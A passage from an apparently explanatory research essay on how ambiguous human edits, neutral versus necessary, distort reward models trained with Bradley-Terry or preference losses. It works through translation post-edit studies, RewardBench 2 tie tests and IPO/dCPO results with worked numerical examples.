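| Acceptable drafts, edited anyway | 0 | 400 |
| Acceptable drafts, left alone | 400 | 400 |
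| Share of edits that were necessary | 100% | 33% |

Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when different values of it predict the same data. If the faults don't show in the texts, the share of necessary edits is unidentifiable, and a classifier trained on this log can't recover it, no matter how many records the log contains.

Knowing which editor handled each draft would help. If all the editors are strict and the drafts are similar, each editor leaves about 40% of them unchanged. In the mixed case, half of the editors leave 80% unchanged and the rest change every draft. But a developer who sees this split still has to decide whether the editors who leave 80% unchanged are strict or careless. Among the professional translators in the previous section, one of those who made the fewest unnecessary changes also missed the largest number of necessary ones.

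### What edits in the opposite direction would show

A developer can also find out what people do when the edited answer is the draft. If they turn "Please send" back into "Could you send" as often as they make the original change, the two sentences are probably about equally good. The balance equation of Misra and colleagues, which appeared earlier as an assumption about users, turns this idea into a measurement:

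$$\frac{P_{\text{edit}}(y \to y' \mid x)}{P_{\text{edit}}(y' \to y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}, \qquad \pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model $\pi_*$ starts from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which wrote the drafts, and shifts probability towards answers that need less editing. Here $c(x,y)$ is the average amount of editing that users do to $y$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences in $c(x,y)$ affect this shift. "Better" here means only that users edit the answer less.

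Suppose the reference model finds the two sentences equally likely, $\beta$ is 1, and users see each sentence as a draft 100 times. If they make 12 edits in each direction, the ratio is 1 and the two sentences have the same expected cost. If they change "Could you send" to "Please send" 12 times and do the reverse 3 times, the ratio is 4, and the expected cost of "Please send" is lower by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

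These counts also connect the equation to the Bradley–Terry model. In the second case, 12 of the 15 records that contain both sentences (80%) have "Please send" as the edited answer. The model predicts that 80% of people would prefer "Please send" if its reward is 1.39 higher.

Counts this small leave the true ratio uncertain. With 12 edits against 3, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 14. With 12 against 12, the plausible range is about 0.5 to 2, so even a tie doesn't rule out a moderate preference.

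The edit counts also depend on how often the reference model writes each answer. Suppose it drafts "Could you send" four times as often as "Please send", and users swap the sentences at random, changing each one 12% of the time. In 500 drafts, 400 say "Could you send" and lead to 48 edits, while 100 say "Please send" and lead to 12. "Please send" is then preferred in the log by 4 to 1, only because the model wrote the other sentence more often.

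Misra and colleagues' assumption rules out such users. When two answers have equal costs, it requires people to change the model's rarer answer into its more common one four times as often as the reverse, which exactly cancels the imbalance in the log. This makes the mathematics work, but there is no obvious reason why people's edits should depend on how often the model gives each answer.

Misra and colleagues show that some users would satisfy the equation exactly. In their example, one of a user's possible answers is best. With four possible answers, the user might turn any draft into the best one 62.5% of the time and into each of the others 12.5% of the time, where leaving a draft alone counts as turning it into itself. The user then makes neutral edits between any two weaker answers equally often in both directions, but moves from a weaker answer to the best one five times as often as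 back. If every change costs one unit, the equation holds only when $\beta$ is about 0.31. So $\beta$ has to match the user's behaviour, and Misra and colleagues assume that it is known. A developer who doesn't know $\beta$ can calculate only the cost difference divided by $\beta$.

A developer can test the equation by adding a third answer, because the ratios must multiply. If people turn A into B four times as often as B into A, and B into C twice as often as C into B, they should turn A into C eight times as often as C into A. If the measured ratio is clearly different from eight, no single set of scores explains the edits.

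Even if the equation holds, the ratio doesn't show whether either sentence meets a minimum standard. A ratio of 4 could mean that both sentences were acceptable and one was somewhat better, or that "Could you send" broke a rule that most users didn't bother to enforce. Reverse edits can help separate neutral edits from directional ones, but they can't separate necessary edits from improvements. Fixed habits also remain a problem because they make neutral edits look like improvements.

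Ordinary logs rarely contain the reverse edit, because it can occur only if the model drafts "Please send the file by Friday." in the same context. That may happen with a one-line email, but two drafts of a three-paragraph answer almost never match word for word, so a typical pair appears only once.

Developers can get around this by counting how often each kind of change occurs, such as replacing "could you" with "please". The Finnish students in the previous section removed pronouns from one system's output far more often than they added them to another's, so these edits clearly tended in one direction. But grouping edits ignores context, and "please" may suit a contractor but sound abrupt to a client.

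### How learners hear a teacher's rewording

Language learners face a similar problem in conversation. When a learner makes an error, the teacher may reply with a recast, which rewords the sentence to correct the error but keeps the meaning. For example, a learner says "Huge wave crashed" and the teacher replies "A huge wave crashed". But teachers also repeat sentences that were already correct. Some researchers have suggested that learners may mistake a recast for just another way of saying the same thing.

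Lyster (1998), in *Recasts, Repetition, and Ambiguity in L2 Classroom Discourse*, analysed more than 18 hours of transcripts from 27 lessons in four primary classrooms where pupils were learning through a second language. The teachers used 377 recasts and repeated pupils' sentences without correcting them even more often. Recasts and repetitions served the same functions in the conversation, in equal proportions. Teachers' approval didn't distinguish them either. It accompanied both equally often, and was just as common when a teacher passed over an error and continued with the topic, because teachers often approved of what a pupil had said whether or not the sentence was correct.

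Lyster's transcripts show how few cues the teachers gave, but not what the pupils understood. Carpenter, Jeon and colleagues (2006), in *Learners' Interpretations of Recasts*, tested what learners understood, using 34 adults in advanced English classes. The researchers had filmed two teachers talking with other learners. Each participant watched 25 clips of one teacher, including nine recasts and nine repetitions, and said whether the teacher was correcting an error, repeating something to understand it, or doing something else. Half of the participants heard the learner's original sentence before the teacher's reply, while the other half watched clips from which the researchers had erased it.

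| Type of recast | Recognised with the original sentence | Recognised without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 19 of 33 (58%) | 10 of 39 (26%) |
| Vocabulary | 17 of 40 (43%) | 10 of 55 (18%) |
| Grammar | 15 of 80 (19%) | 10 of 59 (17%) |
| All | 51 of 153 (33%) | 30 of 153 (20%) |

Participants who didn't hear the original sentence were worse at recognising recasts, and the overall difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.03$). The group that heard the original sentences had more of the grammar recasts, which were the hardest to recognise, so the mix of clips doesn't explain the difference. Within each type of recast, the differences between the groups were not significant.

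The original sentence helped, but the task was still not easy. Learners who had the original sentence mistook 46% of recasts for repetitions, and those without it mistook 48%. Both groups made this mistake more often than they recognised a recast. Grammar recasts were the longest, averaging about ten words compared with three for pronunciation, so the change from "occur" to "occurs" may have been hard to hear.

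The teachers' faces and gestures didn't seem to help either. Fourteen participants thought aloud as they watched, and only one of their 252 comments clearly referred to a non-verbal cue. The participant who made it took a nod and raised eyebrows as approval and wrongly classified the recast as a repetition.

The experiment supports keeping the original answer in a dataset, since the edited text alone shows even less about what happened. But its task was easier than the one a developer faces. Every rewording corrected an error, and the alternative was to repeat a correct sentence, so a computer with both texts could nearly always tell the two apart by checking whether anything had changed. Carpenter and colleagues didn't include rewordings of sentences that were already correct, which are the cases that make edit logs ambiguous.

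### Labelling edits with both texts in view

Translation is a closer test because a reader can check the draft against the source text. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied professional edits to Google's translations from English into Sinhala. Stylistic changes were optional. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 compare the two versions of 200 samples from each of three domains and label the main change in each sample.

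| Main change | News | Wikipedia | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (the draft had the wrong meaning) | 7.5% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| Fluency (the grammar or punctuation was wrong) | 68.0% | 33.0% | 20.5% |
| Style (the draft was correct) | 19.0% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| Complete rewrite with the same meaning | 5.5% | 7.0% | 8.5% |

In one literary edit, the editor corrected a draft that had translated the English "sobbed" as "screamed". In another, which GPT-5.2 labelled as style, the editor replaced a Sinhala spelling of the English word "spider" with the native Sinhala word. Wijesiri and colleagues describe 49.5% of the literary edits as purely stylistic, counting both style edits and complete rewrites. "Purely" is too strong, because GPT-5.2 chose one main category for each sample, so an edit labelled as style could also have fixed a smaller error. The paper is also inconsistent about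 how many of the 200 literary drafts the editors changed, since one passage implies all of them and another implies 146.

Three native speakers of Sinhala then checked the labels on 100 of the literary samples. Their agreement on the type of edit, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is fairly good, but the raters saw GPT-5.2's label, which probably made them agree more than if they had labeled the samples without seeing it. They kept the label by consensus in 95 of the 100.

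They agreed least on style (0.62) and accuracy (0.64), and whether an edit was necessary depends largely on which of these two categories it belongs to. Of the 31 edits that GPT-5.2 labelled as style, the raters moved three to accuracy and one to fluency. If GPT-5.2 mislabelled edits at the same rate in the full sample, the share of stylistic edits and rewrites would fall from 49.5% to about 44%. A classifier with a known error rate can therefore give a useful estimate for a whole dataset even if it mislabels some edits.

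The label describes only the change, though, not the editor's reason for it. If a publisher required native words in children's books, replacing the borrowed word for "spider" would have been necessary. Some other style edits switched between literary and spoken Sinhala, and the wrong choice could spoil a novel's dialogue. The labels also don't separate improvements from neutral changes, since a better synonym and an equally good one both count as style.

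### Testing whether the model's confidence identifies useful edits

A model trained on past edits might be more confident about useful changes than about unnecessary ones. If so, a developer could filter edits by confidence without paying anyone to label them. Wijesiri and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to edit translations, mainly Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google.

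Each output was scored by its translation edit rate (TER), roughly the number of word changes per 100 words needed to match the human editor's version, so lower is better. On literature, the unedited drafts scored 24.98 and the trained model's outputs scored slightly worse, at 25.85. In the 200 labelled samples, the model left 71.5% of the drafts unchanged. It matched the human editor's version in only eight cases, seven of which were punctuation fixes.

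The researchers then penalised the model for departing from the draft:

$$\hat{p}(w) \propto p(w)\, e^{-\lambda\, d(w)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token $w$, and $\hat{p}(w)$ is its probability after the penalty. The distance $d(w)$ is 0 if $w$ appears near the same place in the draft and 1 if it doesn't. With $\lambda = 0$, the model edits freely. With $\lambda = 2.5$, a new token must start out about 12 times as probable as the draft's token to overtake it after the penalty. With a large enough $\lambda$, the model copies the draft.

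If the model has learned some useful edits, a moderate penalty should remove many of the bad ones and make the score better than the unedited draft's. On literature, the score improved as the penalty grew, but only up to the draft's own score. On a set of deliberately poor translations, where editors mostly had real errors to fix, a moderate penalty gave the best result.

The next step was to relax the penalty wherever the model's confidence seemed high. If high confidence identified useful edits, this should have worked better than a uniform penalty.

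| Method | TER, literature | TER, poor translations |
|---|---|---|
| Draft left unedited | 24.98 | 59.19 |
| Free editing | 25.85 | 56.89 |
| Same penalty everywhere | 24.98 | 55.21 |
| Penalty relaxed where the model disfavours the draft's words | 25.37 | 56.58 |
| Penalty relaxed where the model is certain | 25.72 | 56.99 |

The uniform penalty did better in both cases and on English–Marathi translations. Wijesiri and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence doesn't separate useful edits from unnecessary ones.

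The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it appears. The method in that row measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The trained model's entropy was only about 2–7% of the maximum, and the formula squares that fraction, so a penalty of 2.5 shrinks to about 0.01 or less. The method therefore hardly restrained the model, which is why its scores are so close to those for free editing. Copying was the best policy on literature, so any method that allowed more editing was also bound to look worse there.

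The direct measurements are more convincing. The researchers compared each token in the model's output with the draft and the human editor's version. The table gives the share of tokens in each group, with the model's average probability for them in brackets.

| What the model did | Literature | News | Poor translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept what the editor kept | 64.5% (0.95) | 87.0% (0.99) | 29.4% (0.90) |
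| Kept what the editor changed | 29.0% (0.95) | 7.6% (0.97) | 36.9% (0.86) |
| Changed what the editor kept | 5.2% (0.80) | 3.7% (0.90) | 28.4% (0.77) |
| Changed it as the editor did | 1.2% (0.81) | 1.7% (0.95) | 5.3% (0.84) |

On literature, the model was about as confident when it changed something the editor had kept (0.80) as when it made the editor's change (0.81). It was also equally confident about keeping the right words and the wrong ones. For news and the poor translations, its average confidence was somewhat higher for changes that matched the editor's, so confidence may be slightly informative there. But in every setting, the model assigned a probability above 0.9 to between 47% and 77% of the changes the editor hadn't made.

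These "unnecessary edits" are the model's own, judged against what one human editor did. If the model replaced a word with an equally good synonym and the editor had kept the original, the change counted as unnecessary. If the editor made a purely stylistic change and the model didn't, that counted as a missed edit. The experiment shows that confidence poorly predicts whether the model's changes match a particular editor's. It doesn't directly test whether confidence could separate necessary human edits from unnecessary ones.

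### Inconsistent edits

In one test, removing stylistic edits from the training data didn't improve results on literature, though it should have if those edits caused the trouble. Wijesiri and colleagues removed every training example that GPT-5.2 had labelled as style or a complete rewrite, which left about two thirds of the data, and retrained the model. With a penalty of 2, it scored 26.06, worse than both the unedited drafts and a model trained on a random sample of the same size (24.97). Each model had only a single run and was scored against human versions that still contained stylistic edits, so this is weak evidence against filtering in general.

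Their own explanation is that editors fixed the same kind of problem in conflicting ways, which left the model no stable rule to learn. The comparison with Wikipedia supports this. Stylistic edits and rewrites were almost as common in Wikipedia (48.0%) as in literature, but on average the model's edits moved Wikipedia drafts closer to the human versions and literature drafts further away. The two domains must therefore differ in something other than the share of stylistic edits.

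They also support their explanation with the model's gradients, the adjustments each example would make to its parameters during training. The average adjustment was smallest for style edits, which they interpret as conflicting edits cancelling out. But style was also the largest of the four groups, and an average of unrelated adjustments shrinks with the square root of their number. On the poor translations, group size alone accounts for almost all of the differences in average size, so this evidence adds little.

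### Why people can classify edits when confidence can't

The raters saw the English source, the draft, the edited version and the changes between them, whereas the model had only the source and the draft when choosing its words. A reader who sees "screamed" changed to "sobbed" knows which word to check against the English, but without the edit they would first have to suspect that "screamed" was wrong.

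When GPT-5.2 was given the literary edits, it attributed about half of them to errors in the draft. When it was given only the source and the draft, and asked whether the draft contained a genuine error, it flagged 192 of 200 drafts. Editors had changed 75% of the flagged drafts, compared with 73% of all the drafts, so its flags were hardly more informative than flagging every draft.

A smaller model, trained to predict from the source and the draft how much people would edit, did better but was still unreliable. Given one edited and one untouched draft, it would score the edited one higher about 75% of the time. Some of its errors were probably unavoidable, because the source and the draft don't show whether the editor was strict or fussy.

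The raters' judgments also measure something different from a model's confidence. The raters judged whether the draft was wrong, while a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the next word, based on the edits in its training data. If editors always replaced the borrowed word for "spider", a well-trained model should be very confident about making that change, even if both words were equally good. Likewise, a model trained on the emails of someone who always writes "please" should be confident about "Please send" whether the reason is a rule or a habit. Better calibration wouldn't fix this, because even a perfectly calibrated model would predict only what an editor will do, not whether the edit was necessary.

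GPT-5.2 assigned nearly the same labels as the raters when it had the same texts, so the contrast isn't really between people and machines. Both could compare the draft with an English source and with the grammar of Sinhala, standards that don't depend on the individual editor. For many edits to chat answers, the record contains no such standard. Three raters who knew the firm's rule about deadlines would probably agree at once that changing "Could you send" to "Please send" was necessary. If they didn't know the rule, they might well agree, wrongly, that the change was stylistic.

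## What a reward model learns when acceptable answers are marked as losers

A developer who can't tell necessary edits from neutral ones will often train on both the same way, with the edited answer as the winner, so some acceptable answers enter the data as losers. The harm depends largely on whether the neutral edits go in both directions or consistently in one.

### Edits that cancel out and edits that add up

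Take a log with $n_1$ records in which "Please send the file by Friday." replaced "Could you send the file by Friday?" and $n_2$ records with the reverse change. If $g$ is the reward gap between the request and the question, the total Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L(g) = n_1 \log(1+e^{-g}) + n_2 \log(1+e^{g})$$

The loss is smallest when the predicted chance that the request wins equals the share of records in which it won, so $\sigma(g) = n_1/(n_1+n_2)$, or $g = \ln(n_1/n_2)$.

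If neutral edits go both ways equally often, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\ln 1 = 0$, which is correct. Each record pushes the scores apart, but records in the other direction push them back. This random ambiguity does little harm to this comparison in the long run. If people make the change out of habit 90 times and reverse it 10 times, the best-fitting gap is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. This is systematic ambiguity, and collecting ten times as many records from the same people makes the estimate more precise but brings it no closer to zero.

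Random ambiguity is harmless only if there are enough records. With 34 edits that go either way by chance, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 14 occurs about 40% of the time, and a 20 to 14 split gives a gap of 0.36. With 3,400 edits, the gap would typically be about 0.03. Long answers rarely recur word for word, so the random choices cancel out only if the reward model treats similar changes in different texts as the same change.

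Random edits can also hide a real fault. Suppose 60 records come from a firm that forbids staff to phrase deadlines as questions, and the request wins in all of them. Another 40 come from people with no such rule, and the request and the question win 20 times each. If the context doesn't mention the rule, the reward model is trained on 80 wins for the request and 20 for the question, and the reward gap that fits best is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. That is too small for the firm, where the question is unacceptable, and too large for everyone else.

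### Faults and habits in the same data

Real data mix repairs with changes of style. Consider an invented set of 100 edits, in which 66 pairs of answers differ only in whether they have a certain fault and 34 differ only in style. (The 34 matches the percentage of correct but unnecessary edits among the Finnish students, but nothing else in the example is measured.) The edited answer wins every time, even in the few cases where the editor introduced the fault. The reward model gives each answer the score

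$$r = w_f f + w_s s$$

where $f$ is 1 if the answer is free of the fault and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is 1 if it is in the editors' usual style and 0 otherwise. Each pair differs in only one of these, so training fits the two weights separately, by the same rule as before.

| What differs | Edits one way | Edits the other way | Fitted weight | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 62 remove it | 4 introduce it | $\ln(62/4) \approx 2.74$ | 94% for the answer without it |
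| Style | 29 move towards the editors' style | 5 move away from it | $\ln(29/5) \approx 1.76$ | 85% for the editors' style |

If the two styles are equally good, the correct style weight is 0. The reward model's weight still fits the data, because 85% of the style edits favored one style. The model gives each answer a single score, so it can represent the editors' habit only as a difference in quality. The counts and the weight would be the same if the editors had a good reason for their style.

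The weights measure how consistently editors made a change, not how much it mattered. If editors removed a wrong dose from medical advice 62 times and introduced one by accident 4 times, that correction would get a weight of $\ln(62/4)$, or about 2.7. A trivial habit that they followed 99 times out of 100 would get a larger weight of $\ln 99$, or about 4.6.

Weaker habits can add up to the same result. With the weights in the table, a fault-free answer in another style scores 2.74 and a faulty answer in the editors' style scores 1.76, so the reward model gives the fault-free answer a 73% probability of being preferred. If the editors had two separate habits, each with a weight of 1.76, a faulty answer that followed both would score 3.52 and have about a 68% probability of being preferred to a fault-free answer that followed neither.

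RM-Bench, as described in *RightDiff* (2026), tests for this kind of error. Its makers deliberately put errors into some answers and gave others a more attractive style, so a reward model has to judge the content and ignore the presentation to do well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 14 reward models on ordinary preference data and reported their RM-Bench scores in *RewardBench 2*, a paper that introduces another reward model benchmark. The scores ranged from about 66% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model can fail such a test because it overvalues style or because it misses the error, so the overall score doesn't show how much of the failure is due to style. The training data also consisted of comparisons rather than edits.

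### When a feature marks the edited answer

The edited answer won all 100 pairs in the example. If anything in the text shows that a person edited it, the reward model can predict every winner from that alone. The person might type straight quotation marks where the model uses curly ones, delete the model's closing offer of further help, or leave a typo. Let $w_e$ be the weight on such a mark, which every edited answer has and no original answer has. Ignoring the other features, the loss for each record is

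$$\log(1 + e^{-w_e})$$

This loss, like the loss on any single record, keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero. Here no record's loss rises as the weight grows, so the weight keeps growing for as long as training continues.

The mark also reduces what the reward model learns about everything else, because it makes the records so easy to predict that the model gains less by separating faulty answers from sound ones. Once $w_e$ is large, the loss on each record is close to $e^{-\text{gap}}$, and the best fault weight satisfies $62e^{-w_f} = 4e^{w_f}$. The solution is $w_f = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(62/4)$, or about 1.37, which is half its earlier value. The style weight also falls by half, to 0.88.

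Regularisation, which penalises large weights, stops the weight from growing indefinitely. For the mark alone, adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w_e^2$ to the total loss of the 100 records gives a best weight of about 3.4 if $\lambda = 1$ and about 1.6 if $\lambda = 10$. The developer's choice of $\lambda$ determines these values, because without the penalty a larger weight would always lower the loss. Stopping training early has a similar effect.

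Some evidence suggests that reward models respond to traces of a text's origin. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. A reward model tended to rank answers from the language model it was built from, or from that model's close relatives, higher than other reward models did. Reward models whose training data included answers from Tulu, a family of language models, also favoured Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on another dataset did. The effects were slight and the answers were unedited, so the results show only that origin can influence a score.

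A mark of editing may have little effect at first, because the reward model is used to score only answers written by a language model. But if the language model sometimes produces the same mark, further training will reward it for doing so. It could learn to drop its closing offer of help, which might suit many users, or to make typos.

### How reward models score equally good answers

RewardBench 2 includes a set called Ties, with 102 prompts that have several equally correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand with help from language models.

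The Ties score is a weighted combination of two checks. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The second is whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. The paper doesn't give the weights.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5 points, "green" 4, "violet" 2 and "brown" 1. It passes the first check, because brown isn't a colour of the rainbow and comes last. It fails the second, because red and violet are 3 points apart while violet is only 1 point above brown. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those scores mean about 95% of people would prefer "red" to "violet", but only 73% would prefer "violet" to "brown".

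Among the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list, Ties scores range from 67.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 90.6 for a version of LMUnit, Contextual AI's evaluation model. The best model overall on the benchmark, a Skywork reward model, scored 81.2. *VERA* (2026) still uses Malik and colleagues' published results as its comparison and adds GPT-4.1 at 85.4 and GPT-4o at 78.2. It reports 95.5 for its own best 8-billion-parameter judge, but that figure isn't comparable because the judge only had to pick the best of four answers. A judge can do that perfectly while strongly preferring "red" to "violet".

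Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, all with the Bradley–Terry loss, on two collections of preferences. The table gives the Ties score of the best overall model for each combination.

| Starting model | Tulu preferences | Skywork preferences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

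The loss was the same throughout, but the scores ranged from 56 to almost 88. Using both collections gave the best result each time. The habits in one collection may partly offset those in the other, but more data could have helped in other ways, and Malik and colleagues didn't test the reason. The starting model also mattered. A reward model trained on both collections but built on Llama before its instruction training scored only 54.1.

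A high Ties score doesn't require equal scores for equally good answers. If "violet" were 10 points above "brown", the reward model could put "red" 9 points above "violet" and still pass both checks. The prompts are also simpler than most edited texts, because whether a colour is correct is a matter of fact, while two versions of an email may both be fine and still differ in tone, length and directness.

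Some research on reward models doesn't test this ability. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes the Ties prompts because they don't fit its evaluation setting, and tests its methods on the other 1,763 cases, each with one answer marked right and three marked wrong.

Even those labels sometimes mark an acceptable answer as the loser. One prompt in the benchmark's Safety set asks for a recipe for Big Mac sauce. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds both the answer marked as right and a rejected one reasonable, and treats the choice between a detailed and a concise version as subjective. In another case, the answer marked as right is a refusal, on copyright grounds, to write a *Game of Thrones* script, while the rejected answer is a short piece of fan fiction that attempts the task. A reward model that scores the fan fiction higher loses credit for a defensible choice.

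### Whether small gaps identify ties

A reward model that handled equally good answers well would give them similar scores, and a developer could recognise ties by their small score gaps. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides data for testing this. Its benchmark has 3,725 pairs of answers across nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students labelled each pair under a written criterion, such as whether the answer discourages unethical behaviour, and could call the two answers equivalent.

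When the researchers left out ties and required a winner, the models they tested averaged 67.29% accuracy, compared with 56.68% when they included ties and allowed "tie" as an answer. Part of this drop is expected because guessing among three options succeeds less often than guessing between two, so these figures alone don't show how well models recognise ties.

The text results allow a better comparison. The published percentages imply that 366 of the 417 text pairs had a winner and 51, or about 12%, were ties. With ties excluded, the models' average accuracy on text was 78.38%. A model that did equally well on the pairs with a winner and never answered "tie" would get 68.8% of all 417 right. The models actually averaged 67.32% with ties included, so on average they would have done slightly better by always picking a winner. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which scored 78.18% but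 would have scored 76.3% by always picking a winner.

Models that give each answer a numerical score can't directly indicate a tie, so Jin and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if its two scores differed by less than a threshold, choosing the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. Their own Bradley–Terry reward model got 85.79% of the text pairs right when tied pairs were excluded and 75.30% when they were included. Both percentages correspond to 314 correct pairs, so even with the best threshold, calling some pairs ties got no more pairs right than always picking a winner.

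This result means that a developer couldn't have used this reward model's small gaps to label text pairs as ties without making at least as many new errors as the labels corrected. The gaps could still contain some information about ties. Only 12% of the pairs were ties, and a threshold helps only if the pairs below it include more ties than correctly ranked winners. Pairs with small gaps could include an unusually large share of ties without reaching that point. A pair can also tie under one criterion but differ clearly in overall quality.

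The benchmark probably leaves out some of the hardest cases. Jin and colleagues discarded 15% of the data because the annotators couldn't agree on a preference. In many of those pairs, both answers may well have been acceptable and the choice a matter of taste.

### Scores where people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared pairs of answers on which annotators agreed with pairs on which they were divided. Standard reward models, including Bradley–Terry models, failed to distinguish a unanimous preference from a majority preference among people with different tastes. Language models acting as judges also tended to pick a winner when people were divided.

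The way developers prepare data can produce this result. If six of ten annotators prefer the request and four prefer the question, and the developer keeps all ten votes, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of $\ln(6/4)$, or about 0.41. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the record is the same as if all ten had preferred the request, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. An edit log usually has only one editor for each draft, so it lacks the other nine votes, and other people's edits to similar drafts can only partly replace them.

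*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined requests with no single right answer, such as brainstorming prompts, and collected 25 independent human judgements for each example. Reward models' scores followed human ratings less closely where people's tastes differed, even though the answers were of comparable overall quality. The same was true of scores from language models acting as judges.

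A weaker match is partly to be expected, even from a good reward model. When several answers have almost the same average rating, the scores have little difference to reflect, and chance variation among 25 people can change the order. Giving widely different scores to answers that people rate equally is a more serious error. The weaker match doesn't show how far apart the scores were, so it is less direct evidence of that error than the Ties test.

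### From a score gap to a single wording

Reward models matter mainly for what they do to the language model. Developers commonly train the language model to obtain high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If training reaches the best possible result under this penalty, it changes the odds of one wording against another as DPO does, multiplying them by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Malik and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ in their main experiments with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for this kind of training. At that setting, and if the reference model used both wordings equally often:

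| Reward gap | Where such a gap might come from | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | neutral edits that cancel exactly | 1 to 1 |
| 0.05 | slight chance imbalance | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.36 | 20 edits against 14 by chance | about 1,250 to 1 |
| 1.76 | the editors' habit in the invented example | over $10^{15}$ to 1 |

The odds show why a small score gap between equally good answers matters more in training than in a ranking. "Could you send" almost disappears from the model's emails, even though no single email is worse as a result. The odds don't predict how often a real model would use the phrase, because training usually stops well short of this point and developers may rescale the scores.

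When a reward model is used to choose the best of several answers, it picks the one with the highest score, however small the gap. Malik and colleagues also tested this use, with 16 answers to each prompt. If a language model writes each of the two sentences half the time, at least one of 16 drafts will contain the preferred wording in 99.998% of cases, and the reward model will choose it even if its score is only 0.001 higher. A good Ties score wouldn't prevent this, because it requires only that gaps among correct answers be smaller than their margin over wrong ones.

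Malik and colleagues designed the second check in the Ties score with this risk in mind. They argue that it makes the pressure towards correct answers stronger than the pressure towards less variety among them. However, their experiments don't measure variety, and the usual tests can miss its loss. Three of their reward models, trained from the same starting model on the same preference data but with different settings, had Ties scores of 31.1, 40.3 and 51.7. After PPO training with each one, the language model averaged 60.2, 60.7 and 59.5 respectively on nine standard tasks, up from 54.1. A poor Ties score evidently didn't prevent good results on those tasks, but the average would be the same whether the language model had kept ten good ways to phrase an answer or only one.

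*Artificial Hivemind* measured variety in answers to open-ended questions. A single language model often gave similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and different models also gave very similar answers to each other. We would expect this if reward models favoured one good answer over the rest, but overlapping training texts or supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples could also cause it, and the study didn't isolate the effect of reward models.

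Some steps from neutral edits to a loss of variety have been measured, and others are inferred. Translation researchers have measured unnecessary edits and found that some, such as the Finnish students' deletion of pronouns, mostly go one way. Benchmarks show that reward models often score equally good answers too far apart or pick a winner where people see a tie. Other measurements show that language models' answers lack variety. Mathematically, training amplifies gaps in reward, at least in the ideal case. We can still only infer that neutral edits cause the unwarranted gaps in real reward models, and that these gaps account for a substantial part of the lost variety.

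No published study appears to have tested the first of these inferences by training one reward model on necessary edits and another on neutral ones. Wijesiri and colleagues came close when they removed the edits that GPT-5.2 had labelled as stylistic and retrained on the rest, but their model edited translations rather than scoring them. A first test could train one reward model on the edits they removed and another on an equal number of those they kept, though it would still mix neutral edits with improvements unless someone separated the two first.

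## How different training rules cope with ambiguous edits

Until someone runs such an experiment, a developer whose log doesn't separate corrections from acceptable alternatives still has to choose a training rule. Training on the edited answer alone is safer if the original was just as good, but training the model to prefer the edited answer to the original is more useful if the original was faulty. Two research groups have compared these methods, one on translators' post-edits and the other on edits by simulated users.

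### Examples and rankings on translators' edits

Berger and colleagues trained TowerBase, a multilingual language model, on the German and Russian post-edits described earlier. The study compared supervised fine-tuning with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with the loss

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

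DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference between the two answers' log-ratios grows, but IPO's loss is smallest when that difference is exactly $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used here, the target is 5, which means raising the odds of the edited answer against the original by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150. IPO therefore limits how far a neutral edit can separate two good answers, but it sets the same target for neutral and necessary edits.

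A third method, which Berger and colleagues call dCPO, adds the supervised loss to the IPO loss. They also tried both kinds of preference training after supervised fine-tuning. The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, the automatic measure of translation quality, run without reference translations.

| Source of the translation | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine translations | 94.47 | 91.35 |
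| Human post-edits | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| TowerBase before training | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| dCPO | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then dCPO | 97.57 | 94.76 |

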